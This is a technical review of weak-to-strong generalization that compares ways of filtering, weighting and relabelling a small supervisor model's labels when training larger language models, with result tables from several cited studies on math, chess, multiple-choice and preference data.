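Developers often have more questions available than they need for training. A developer who wants 5,000 training examples and plans to discard half can have the supervisor label 10,000 questions. Filtering then requires extra queries but doesn't shrink the training set, so the developer only needs to know how much cleaner labels help at a fixed size.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues made this comparison on five multiple-choice datasets, using the smallest model of each family as the supervisor. Each student trained on the same number of examples with randomly chosen weak labels, the supervisor's most confident labels, labels chosen by a trust score learned from its internal states, or true labels. These are average accuracies for four of the eight students:

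| Student | Random weak labels | Most confident | Highest trust score | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3% | 69.2% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The last column shows roughly how much any filter could achieve here. Across all eight students, true labels beat random weak labels by 0.6 to 6.5 points, or about 2.5 on average. The most confident labels achieved almost none of that gain, scoring between −0.3 and 0.4 points above random weak labels. Confidence was measured by the length-adjusted probability of the answer's text, which separated correct from wrong answers less well than agreement did in earlier comparisons. Filtering by the entropy of repeated answers might therefore do better, but this experiment did not test it.

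### Spending a fixed budget

If better labels are for sale, the developer also has to decide how to divide the money. Mallen and Belrose set the price of a true label at $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10, in an invented currency. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the true ones, and part of each set went to deciding when to stop. The best results for each budget, averaged over several yes/no tasks, were:

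| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, weak labels are the better choice because the student needs as many labels as possible. On a large budget, the student can learn the task from true labels alone. In between, a mixture works best. With $257, making 90% of the labels weak means buying about 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones, which splits the money almost evenly. When a better supervisor, Qwen-1.5 4B, supplied the weak labels, they were more effective on their own, and the case for a mixture was weaker.

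Under the squared rule, however, a weak label at a tenth of the price of a true one is the better buy at any budget if (1 − 2η)² is more than 0.1, which means an accuracy above 66%. On MMLU the weak labels were 70% accurate, yet Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which GPT-4o-mini did better with them than with true labels alone. The rule fails because, as described above, the weak labels' errors do not average out and a capable student soon has all the true labels it needs.

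Xu and colleagues filtered their weak labels, which Mallen and Belrose did not, by keeping only the tissue images on which BiomedCLIP was confident. That left 51% of the labels and raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%, a gain of about 11% in effective labels under the squared rule. The effect on the student again depended on how much good data it had. Filtering lowered the student's AUROC by 0.005 to 0.007 when it had 20 or fewer expert labels, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when it had 50 or more.

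By then, however, the weak labels were barely useful. At 50 expert labels, adding 50,000 unfiltered weak ones raised the student's AUROC only from 0.832 to 0.846. At 100 or more, the student did better without unfiltered weak labels. With 5,000 expert labels, adding 50,000 weak ones lowered its AUROC from 0.970 to 0.874. Part of this harm comes from the training method, which mixed the two kinds of label and gave every label equal weight, so the weak ones dominated. Training on the weak labels first, as Mallen and Belrose did, might have done less damage.

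Before choosing a cutoff, a developer with some true labels should check whether the weak ones help at all. Xu and colleagues propose training one student on the true labels alone and another almost entirely on weak labels, then comparing them on a held-out set of true labels. If the first student does at least as well, the developer should leave out the weak labels. In 39 of 42 settings using skin lesion photographs and chest X-rays, this test correctly predicted whether adding weak labels would help. The three misses all had 10 or 20 expert labels, and the effect there was too small to distinguish from chance.

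## The hard and rare questions that a strict cutoff removes

An entropy filter is most likely to discard questions that are hard for the supervisor or on topics it handles poorly, because its answers disagree most on these. A stricter cutoff therefore leaves an easier and narrower training set, and cleaner labels may not make up for that if the student later has to answer hard questions. The squared rule for effective numbers of labels does not account for this loss because it treats every question as equally useful.

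### Cleaner labels, worse students

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had small chat models label math problems for larger pretrained models. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B. The training questions were 7,000 problems from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

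The supervisor wrote ten step-by-step solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the weak label. A problem stayed in the training set if that answer's share reached the cutoff. This works much like a cutoff on entropy, because with ten answers, a share of at least 70% means an entropy of at most 0.94.

These are the students' test accuracies at several cutoffs, with the supervisor and the ceiling model for comparison:

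| Minimum majority share | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
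| Ceiling (true labels) | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

Label accuracy kept rising as the cutoff became stricter, but student accuracy peaked and then fell. Filtering with a well-chosen cutoff raised Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.20% to 80.28%, almost as high as training on true labels. But when Shi and colleagues kept only the MATH problems on which all ten answers matched, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did worse than its own supervisor.

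The best cutoff was 70% in three of the four columns and 30% in the fourth, DeepSeek on MATH. DeepSeek, the supervisor, solved only 11% of the test problems there, so few of its answers could have reached a 90% share. The student trained on the answers that did scored lower than one trained without a filter.

The exact position of each peak is uncertain. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy was between 79.0% and 80.3% at every cutoff from 30% to 90%, and the margin of error on 1,319 test problems is about two points. The MATH test has only 500 problems and a margin of about four points. The fall from 32.6% to 22.6% is too large to come from the choice of test problems, although one bad training run could explain it.

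Shi and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek MATH test on 5,000 problems. Students trained with cutoffs of 30%, 40% and 50% scored 20.0%, 17.6% and 16.8%, the same order as before. On 500 problems, the student with the 30% cutoff had beaten the ceiling model, with a PGR of 1.20, but on 5,000 its PGR was 0.99, just below the ceiling.

### Easier questions and fewer topics

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the questions that remain after filtering. As the cutoff became stricter, the average difficulty of the training problems dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale. Counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31% of the training set, and the shares of several other small categories also fell.

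The number of counting and probability problems fell more sharply than those percentages, because the whole training set was also shrinking. If the strictest cutoff kept 2,000 of the 6,000 problems, for example, the number would have dropped from about 650 to 86.

The smaller training set could also explain why the student does worse, since having fewer examples can hurt a student even when their difficulty stays the same. Shi and colleagues did not hold the number of examples fixed. A fairer test would compare the strictly filtered set with a random sample of the same size from a loosely filtered one. Without that comparison, their results show that a very strict cutoff can hurt the student, but not how much of the harm comes from losing the hard problems.

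### Relabelling the discarded questions

A student trained on filtered labels often ends up better than its supervisor, so it may be able to answer questions on which the supervisor's answers disagreed. Shi and colleagues use it to recover some of them:

1. Train the student on the questions that pass the first cutoff.
2. Have this student answer each discarded question several times, and take its most common answer as the new label.
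3. Keep only the new labels whose majority share reaches a second cutoff.
4. Add these questions to the first set, and train a fresh copy of the large model on both.

The recovered questions brought the mix of difficulties and topics closer to the original. With the best pair of cutoffs, Llama 3's score rose from 80.28% to 81.50% on GSM8K and from 34.4% to 35.2% on MATH. DeepSeek's rose from 71.1% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 21.2% to 21.8% on MATH. The MATH gains amount to four test problems for Llama 3 and three for DeepSeek.

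The new labels need the second filter. With a first cutoff of 60%, the Llama student scored 80.07% on GSM8K before relabelling. Relabelling with the second filter raised this to 81.50%, but adding all the new labels without a filter lowered it to 78.84%. The 81.50% is the best result from four second cutoffs, so it slightly exaggerates the difference. Still, each of the 16 combinations of cutoffs that Shi and colleagues ran for this model on GSM8K beat the run with the same first cutoff and no second filter.

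Relabelling itself was less dependable on MATH. Counting every combination that Shi and colleagues report gives a more mixed picture than the best results do:

| Models and dataset | Combinations of cutoffs | Combinations that beat the student before relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 12 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 8 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 15 | 4 |

For Llama 3 on MATH, relabelling usually made the student worse. The reported gain depends on choosing the second cutoff by its test score, which requires true labels.

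Relabelling seems to help mainly by making up for a poor first cutoff. For DeepSeek on MATH, students trained with first cutoffs of 30% and 50% scored 21.2% and 17.6%. After relabelling, their best scores were 21.8% and 20.6%, which narrowed the gap from 3.6 points to 1.2.

DeepSeek improved slightly again in a third round, from 72.94% to 73.77% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH. But only one of the three cutoffs that Shi and colleagues tried on each dataset produced a gain.

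Yu and colleagues also relabel in rounds, but they start by training the model on 2,000 easier problems with true answers. If the model is too uncertain about a question in one round, the improved model tries it again in the next. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.6% before training to 37.1%, 38.6% and 40.3% after successive rounds. Some of this rise may come from the extra training rather than the harder questions.

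In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used each trained student to label puzzles for the next larger model. With filtering at every step, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without filtering, the chain raised Qwen3-14B's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. As with relabelling on GSM8K, a better supervisor helped much more when its labels were filtered. But a second filter cannot remove misconceptions the student has copied from its supervisor.

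*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps every question. The student predicts which questions it can answer and labels those itself. The weak supervisor labels the rest, and its labels are smoothed by comparing related examples. The result depends on how well the student predicts which questions it can answer.

### How far easy questions go

Losing hard questions matters less if a student can learn to answer them by training on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often can. They trained models on either easy or hard questions with true labels, tested both on hard questions, and computed

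supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is a model's accuracy on the hard test. This works like the PGR, with the untrained model in place of the supervisor and the model trained on hard questions as the ceiling. For Llama-2-70B on four datasets, it was usually between 70% and 100%.

The researchers used very little training data, as few as eight or ten examples in a prompt. They suggest that easy questions, like weak labels, mostly draw out knowledge the model already has. A student model without this knowledge would gain less.

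One of their experiments resembles the choice made when filtering labels. They assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on high-school science questions from MMLU gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did.

Training questions can still be too easy. Models tested on college science recovered 74% of the supervision gap when trained on eighth-grade questions, but 57% when trained on third-grade ones.

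Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here a model has an even chance of answering correctly when its ability θ equals the question's difficulty β. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, fine-tuning often made the model worse.

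The studies disagree partly because they measured difficulty differently and used different baselines. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found are only weakly related to how hard questions are for models. A set of "hard" questions chosen by grade may therefore contain many that are easy for a model. Hase and colleagues also asked whether easy questions work almost as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues asked whether easy questions improve on a model that had already been through chatbot training.

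An entropy filter removes questions that are hard for a particular model, which is closer to the second study's definition of difficulty. But a filter usually leaves a mixture of levels, as in MATH, where the average fell by less than one level, so it restricts the data much less than training on a single tenth of the difficulty range.

The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning and reasoning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped except plain supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, helped most. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, as do most weak-to-strong experiments, so their students may benefit less from easy questions than students trained with rewards.

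### Separating difficulty from label accuracy

Filtering leaves cleaner labels and easier questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the two effects with chess puzzles, which come with difficulty ratings. Their trust-score filter selected puzzles with lower ratings than those in a random sample.

For a control, they grouped the puzzles by rating and drew at random from each group, in the same proportions as in the filtered set. The control was as easy as the filtered set, but nothing had removed its wrong labels. They also trained students on the filtered puzzles with the true moves as labels. These are the accuracies for students supervised by Qwen3-0.6B:

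| Student | Weak labels, random puzzles | Weak labels, matched difficulty | Weak labels, filtered puzzles | True labels, random puzzles | True labels, filtered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 43.6% |

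Matching the filtered set's difficulty produced about four-fifths of the filter's gain for the smallest student and a third for the next smallest. The same matching slightly lowered accuracy for the two larger students, so easier puzzles cannot explain why the filter helped them. The smaller students may have gained partly from more accurate labels, because the supervisor presumably makes fewer mistakes on easy puzzles.

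All the labels in the last two columns are true, so label accuracy is the same in both. Choosing the filtered puzzles instead of random ones changed accuracy by +1.8, −1.0, −0.8 and +3.7 points, from the smallest student to the largest. The 14-billion-parameter student therefore benefited from the choice of puzzles even with perfect labels. Lower difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, because the matched control hurt this student, so the filter must have selected puzzles that were useful in some other way. In this experiment, at least, removing harder puzzles did little damage.

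### Why a student can answer questions its supervisor did not cover

Discarding a question has the same effect as having the supervisor abstain on it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies when a student trained only on the questions the supervisor labels can also answer the others.

Their theory relies on neighbours, which are questions similar enough that a good student should answer them alike, such as two paraphrases of the same film review. Suppose the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, and the uncovered questions have enough covered neighbours. If the student makes many mistakes on uncovered questions, it must also make many on their covered neighbours, where its answers would contradict correct weak labels. A student that fits the weak labels well therefore cannot make many mistakes on the uncovered questions.

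A number c measures how well the two sets connect. Any sufficiently large group containing a share p of the uncovered questions must have neighbours among more than a share c × p of the correctly labelled covered questions, and likewise for the wrongly labelled ones. In the simplest case, where the student always answers neighbours alike and the condition holds for groups of every size, the theorem gives

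error on uncovered questions ≤ (e − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong and e is the share of covered questions on which the student disagrees with the weak label. The bound applies separately to each group of questions with the same true answer.

With c = 1, this is the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels, solved for the student's error rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 26% of all labels, its error on uncovered questions is at most 10%. The upper limit rises to 21% with c = 0.8 and to 53% with c = 0.5, which is too high to be useful for a yes/no question. A stricter cutoff lowers α but may also lower c, because the discarded questions have fewer close neighbours left in the training set. Shi and colleagues use this argument to explain why their students got worse.

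Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their rule labeled a review "positive" if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", "negative" if it contained "horrible" more often, and gave no label otherwise. They trained a simple classifier on these labels, using a pretrained model's numerical representations of the reviews' meaning. In each of five runs, the classifier mislabeled at most 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the rule had left unlabeled.

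The choice of student matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could fit every label by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would then have no basis for judging reviews that contain neither word. Film reviews are also a favourable case, because a review without either word can mean nearly the same thing as one with them, whereas a hard mathematics problem is rarely a paraphrase of an easy one.

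Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) use a version of this theory to study which questions a student most needs, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They distinguish easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. Suppose a review contains "horrible" and mentions leaving the cinema after twenty minutes. The rule labels it correctly because of "horrible", and a capable student can learn from it that leaving early is a sign of a negative review. The student can then classify reviews that mention leaving early but don't contain "horrible".

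On this account, a filter should remove questions that contain only hard patterns, since their weak labels are close to guesses. The most valuable questions contain both easy and hard patterns, and if the cutoff were strict enough to remove them too, the student would learn little beyond what the supervisor can already do.

Questions with only easy patterns also have low entropy, so low entropy alone does not identify these valuable questions. Shin and colleagues first remove the questions on which the supervisor has low confidence, then search the rest for questions whose numerical representations resemble those of the removed ones. The removed questions therefore help decide which of the others to keep, even without reliable labels.

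They tested this with Qwen1.5-0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets, varying the share of training questions that seemed to contain both patterns. Students generally improved as that share rose. But where such questions were scarce, requiring a high share left too few examples, and the student could perform worse than its supervisor.

Some self-training methods also discard questions on which the model's answers agree too much. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) removes a question if every sampled answer matches the proposed one, since a model that already solves the question reliably has little to learn from it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) sets a lower and an upper limit on the majority share and requires the most common answer to have a clear lead over the second most common.

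In those methods, a model learns from its own answers, so how much those answers agree indicates both whether a label is reliable and whether the question is still worth practising. When a separate supervisor provides the labels, its unanimous answers suggest that a label is clean, but only the student's own answers can show whether the student can already solve the question.

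## Weighting labels and using other reliability scores

A cutoff keeps a question just below it and drops one just above it, although their labels are about equally likely to be correct. One alternative is to keep every question and give the more reliable labels more weight in training. Another is to keep the cutoff but replace entropy with a score that better separates correct labels from wrong ones.

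### Weights from repeated answers

Guo and Yang tried weighting as well as filtering. If an answer makes up a share p of the supervisor's answers to a question, its weight is

weight = e^(p/T) / (e^(p₁/T) + … + e^(p_K/T))

Here p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K distinct answers, and T controls how strongly the weights favour common answers. Guo and Yang set T to 0.2 and multiply the student's training loss on each answer by that answer's weight. In their example, the five answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so 2% gets a weight of 0.16, while 5% and 10% get 0.42 each. If all five answers match, each has a weight of 1, and if they all differ, each has a weight of 0.2. An error repeated in all five answers therefore gets the full weight, and it would also pass any entropy cutoff.

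These are the students' accuracies in percent, with filtering first and weighting second, when each method used all the data it allows:

| Supervisor and student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 82.7 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 48.1 | 76.5 / 79.6 | 6.2 / 6.1 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 86.1 / 85.9 | 45.8 / 50.7 | 82.0 / 80.8 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | 86.1 / 84.8 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 80.9 / 77.8 | 7.4 / 7.8 |
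| Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 89.9 | 60.3 / 59.7 | 85.9 / 84.1 | 10.5 / 12.4 |

Filtering scores higher in ten of the 16 cells and weighting in five, with one tie, but their overall averages are almost the same (56.6% and 56.7%). The weighted students also trained on roughly twice as many examples, since weighting discards none.

At matched size, filtering did better than weighting in all eight comparisons on HellaSwag and ETHICS, by an average of 7.5 points on ETHICS, but weighting did better in all four on MMLU, by an average of 2.1 points. A filter may leave too few questions on some of MMLU's 57 subjects.

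The formula may be one reason for the poor results on ETHICS, where every question has two possible answers. Suppose the supervisor's answers split 3 to 2. Without weights, the majority answer leads by one, compared with five when the answers are unanimous. With weights, the three majority answers total 2.19 and the two minority answers total 0.54, a lead of 1.66. The weights therefore strengthen the majority answer on questions where the supervisor is unsure, many of which a filter would remove.

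### What good weights could gain

The squared rule for effective numbers of labels extends to weights. For a yes/no label that is correct with probability p, let c = 2p − 1, which is the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If each label has a weight w, then

effective number = (sum of w × c)² / (sum of w²)

Filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. The effective number is largest when each label's weight is proportional to its c, and it then equals the sum of c² over all the labels.

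In the earlier set of 10,000 labels, the best half is 85% accurate and the rest 55%. Weighting all the labels equally is worth 1,600 clean labels, and keeping only the best half is worth 2,450. Weights of 0.7 for the best half and 0.1 for the rest raise this to 2,500. Ideal weights are never worse than a cutoff, but here they are barely better than a well-chosen one. Their main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find the right cutoff.

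Weights also depend on the size of the confidence scores, while a filter that keeps the best half depends only on their order. Suppose the supervisor is overconfident and rates the two halves at 95% and 80%. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.6, and the effective number falls to about 2,030. The filter still gives an effective number of 2,450, because the overconfidence has not changed the order.

### Confidence weights for preference labels

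*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compares weighting labels to filtering them at a range of cutoffs. Each training example is a prompt with two replies, and the label marks the better reply. The researchers replaced the last layer of a small model, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that the model gives each reply a single score, then trained it on 30% of the human labels. The model then labelled the other 70% of the pairs, and its labels matched the human labels on 63% to 69% of those pairs.

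If d is the higher score minus the lower one, the model's probability that it has chosen the better reply is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The weight of the label is

weight = 2 × (1/(1 + e^(−d)) − 0.5)

A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The weight equals c in the calculation above, so it is ideal by the squared rule if the small model is calibrated. With two replies, the weight always falls as the entropy of the model's probabilities rises. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest weights is therefore the same as an entropy cutoff at the 30th percentile, although the entropy comes from one set of probabilities rather than repeated queries.

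In one example, both replies in a pair read "You're welcome." The model gave that pair a weight of 0.03, which is sensible, since neither reply is better.

The researchers then trained larger students from the same model families, OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO, a method that makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The data came from a collection of human preferences with one part about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. To score a student, they used a separate reward model, which rates replies. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which it rated the student's reply above one from the same model before preference training:

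| Student and data | Top 30% | Top 40% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All, unweighted | All, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, harmless | 72.3 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| OPT, helpful | 70.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
| OPT, both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, harmless | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen, helpful | 58.7 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 70.8 |
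| Qwen, both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 75.2 |

Strict cutoffs helped in every row. Keeping the top 30% gave the best average across the two students on all three datasets. In individual rows, the best cutoff was 40% for OPT on the combined data and for Qwen on the helpful data, and 30% in the other four. Afzali and colleagues regard this variation as the main practical problem with filtering, because a developer cannot know the best cutoff in advance.

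Weighting beat every cutoff in the table. It averaged 72.3% over the six rows, compared with 68.5% for the top 30%. For Qwen alone, the averages were 72.7% and 66.9%. Much of this lead comes from Qwen on the helpful data, where weighting was 10.6 points ahead of the best cutoff. In the other five rows, its lead averaged two points.

A lead of that size is somewhat uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. The estimates of variation for the main results come from splitting the test prompts into three groups, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. For OPT on the helpful data, the score drops from 70.1% to 66.3% and then rises to 68.0% as the cutoff loosens, which suggests that random differences of a few points are common.

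The baselines also differ between experiments. On the combined data, the Qwen student trained on human labels scored 61.8% in the cutoff experiments but 71.1% in the main comparison of methods, where the weighted student scored 75.2%. If the training differed between the two, that may explain part of weighting's lead over filtering.

Using a reward model as the judge adds another uncertainty. In five of the six rows, the student trained on all the weak labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on human labels. The small model may have smoothed out inconsistencies between human raters, but the judge may also share some of the small model's preferences. GPT-4 also preferred the weighted students on average in the main comparison, but the researchers did not use it to compare weighting with filtering.

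The form of the weights mattered too. With the Qwen models, using the probability itself as the weight lowered the average from 72.7% to 69.4%. Under this scheme, labels with a probability of 0.5, which are no better than a coin toss, still get a weight of 0.5. Two other formulas, based on the raw difference in scores and capped at 1, averaged 68.4% and 70.1%.

Weighting does not correct errors the small model has learned. When the researchers flipped some of its training labels to favour harmful replies, the weighted student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% with 5% of the labels flipped to 65.1% with 20%. An unweighted comparison method fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%. In another test, the small model labelled new replies that the student generated during training. These differed from the replies the small model was trained on, and weighting no longer helped. On the combined data,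 the weighted student scored 55.1% and the unweighted one 56.3%, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model supplied the labels.

### Labels that match those of similar examples

The cut statistic, which Lang and colleagues used in their tests of subset selection, replaces entropy with a comparison between examples. It requires a numerical representation of each example, such as the internal state of a pretrained language model that has read the text. The procedure is:

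1. Link each example to its 20 nearest neighbours in this representation, with more weight on closer ones.
2. Add up the weights of the links to neighbours with a different label. These links are "cut".
3. Calculate what this total would be on average, and how much it would vary, if the labels were assigned at random in their overall proportions.
4. Subtract the random average from the actual total and divide by the standard deviation. Keep the examples with the lowest results.

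Suppose an example has 20 equally close neighbours and half of all the labels are positive. If labels were random, about 10 neighbours would disagree with the example's label, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If only two disagree, the score is −3.6, and the filter probably keeps the example. If 12 disagree, the score is 0.9, and the filter probably removes it.

The comparison with random labels favours rare classes. A label that makes up 10% of the set would disagree with 18 of its 20 neighbours by chance, so an example whose label disagrees with only 10 scores −6.0. A label that makes up 90% of the set scores only −1.5 even when all 20 neighbours agree. This can stop a filter from discarding rare classes, but it can also make the filter keep a cluster of examples that share the same wrong, rare label.

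The cut statistic selected cleaner labels than entropy on Yelp reviews, probably because it uses the text of each review. The labels came from seven keyword rules and a ready-made sentiment model. Entropy depends only on the outputs of these eight sources, so two reviews with the same outputs have the same entropy even if their texts differ. If a review says "not good" and only the rule for "good" applies, majority voting labels it positive with zero entropy. The cut statistic can expose this error if the review's neighbours are other negative reviews and most of them are labelled correctly. The advantage over entropy was largest for majority voting, which is poorly calibrated.

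The cut statistic can therefore catch some repeated errors, as long as the supervisor labels similar examples correctly. If the supervisor mislabels a whole neighbourhood, the wrong labels agree with one another and the filter keeps them.

Results also depend on the representation used to select examples. Lang and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with majority-vote labels and got 78.3% accuracy without selection. Accuracy rose to 81.9% when they selected examples with a general-purpose BERT representation, and to 87.2% with a BERT that had already learned sentiment from a different dataset. But that second BERT had learned from true labels for the same kind of task, and a developer may not have such labels.

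The method also needs labels that mean the same thing for every example, such as "positive". Numerical answers to mathematics problems and option letters in multiple-choice tests don't meet this requirement, so a developer would first have to turn such questions into yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer is correct. Even then, two similar questions may have different answers.

When an example's neighbours suggested a different label, Lang and colleagues tried giving it the neighbours' majority label instead of discarding it. This mostly failed to improve either the labels or the students. On hard examples, most of the neighbours' labels may be wrong too.

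In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) combine agreement between supervisors with a different neighbourhood score. They train a model to judge the individual steps of an argument about biology, such as whether reducing the activity of one gene affects another. Several automated supervisors label each step as correct or incorrect. The first score is one minus the variance of these labels, which ranks steps in the same order as entropy would. The second is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps. It measures whether the supervisors agree on similar steps, not whether those steps have the same label, so if all the supervisors make the same error across a topic, the mislabelled steps still score high on both.

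Splitting each of the two scores into high and low gives four groups of steps. Chan and colleagues choose training examples so that the four groups are about equally common, and can then exclude the labels of chosen groups from the loss. They don't keep only the group in which both scores are high, because many of its steps are easy. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps. Their method requires several supervisors and a suitable measure of similarity. Because similar wording can describe unrelated biology, they restrict neighbours to steps about similar genes. The supervisors also use the true final answer to each question, which is missing in most uses of weak labels.

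### Scores from the supervisor's internal states

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small neural network, which they call a neural trust function, to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer internal state at the last token of the answer. To train it, they have the supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known, and they mark each response right or wrong. The network then gives each new weak label a trust score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the labels with the highest scores.

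The network needs only one answer per question, so scoring takes less compute than calculating entropy from five or ten. But it has to be trained on true labels. For chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 when it trained on 100 puzzles with known answers, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The internal state must also come from the end of the answer, because the AUROC was 0.74 with the state from the end of the question.

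The true labels can come from a different dataset if the format is the same. A network trained on MMLU had an average AUROC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets, compared with 0.82 for networks trained on those datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the size of MMLU, which supplied about 100,000 training questions. Overlap may also contribute, because MMLU's training collection includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the AUROC was between 0.997 and 1.000 on ARC and OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The SciQ and SocialIQA results are therefore probably a better guide to performance on new questions.

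The signal largely disappeared when the question format changed. A network trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, only slightly better than guessing. A developer with a new kind of task therefore needs true labels for questions in that task's format.

On the multiple-choice datasets, as the earlier comparison showed, students trained on the most trusted labels did about as well as students trained on true labels. These are some of the accuracies on mathematics and chess, in percent:

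| Test | Supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Most confident | Highest trust score | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

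The clearest gain is for Llama3.1-8B. It scored 45.8% before training, so random and confident weak labels made it worse, while trusted ones improved it almost as much as true labels did. The gains on AIME are much smaller. In chess, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the most confident labels than with the most trusted ones, and the OLMo2-13B student ended 13 points below the one trained on true labels. About 93% of its selected labels were correct, so wrong labels alone can hardly explain the gap. The filter may have left out puzzles that the student needed, although the difficulty control with Qwen models showed little harm from this.

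As in the earlier comparison, "most confident" refers to the log-probability of a single answer. The paper does not test the entropy of repeated answers, so none of these results shows that trust scores are better than entropy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also improved the confidence score a good deal by putting five worked examples before each multiple-choice question. Filtering by confidence then achieved about 64% of the trust scores' average gain over random weak labels. Five examples are far easier to obtain than thousands of true labels.

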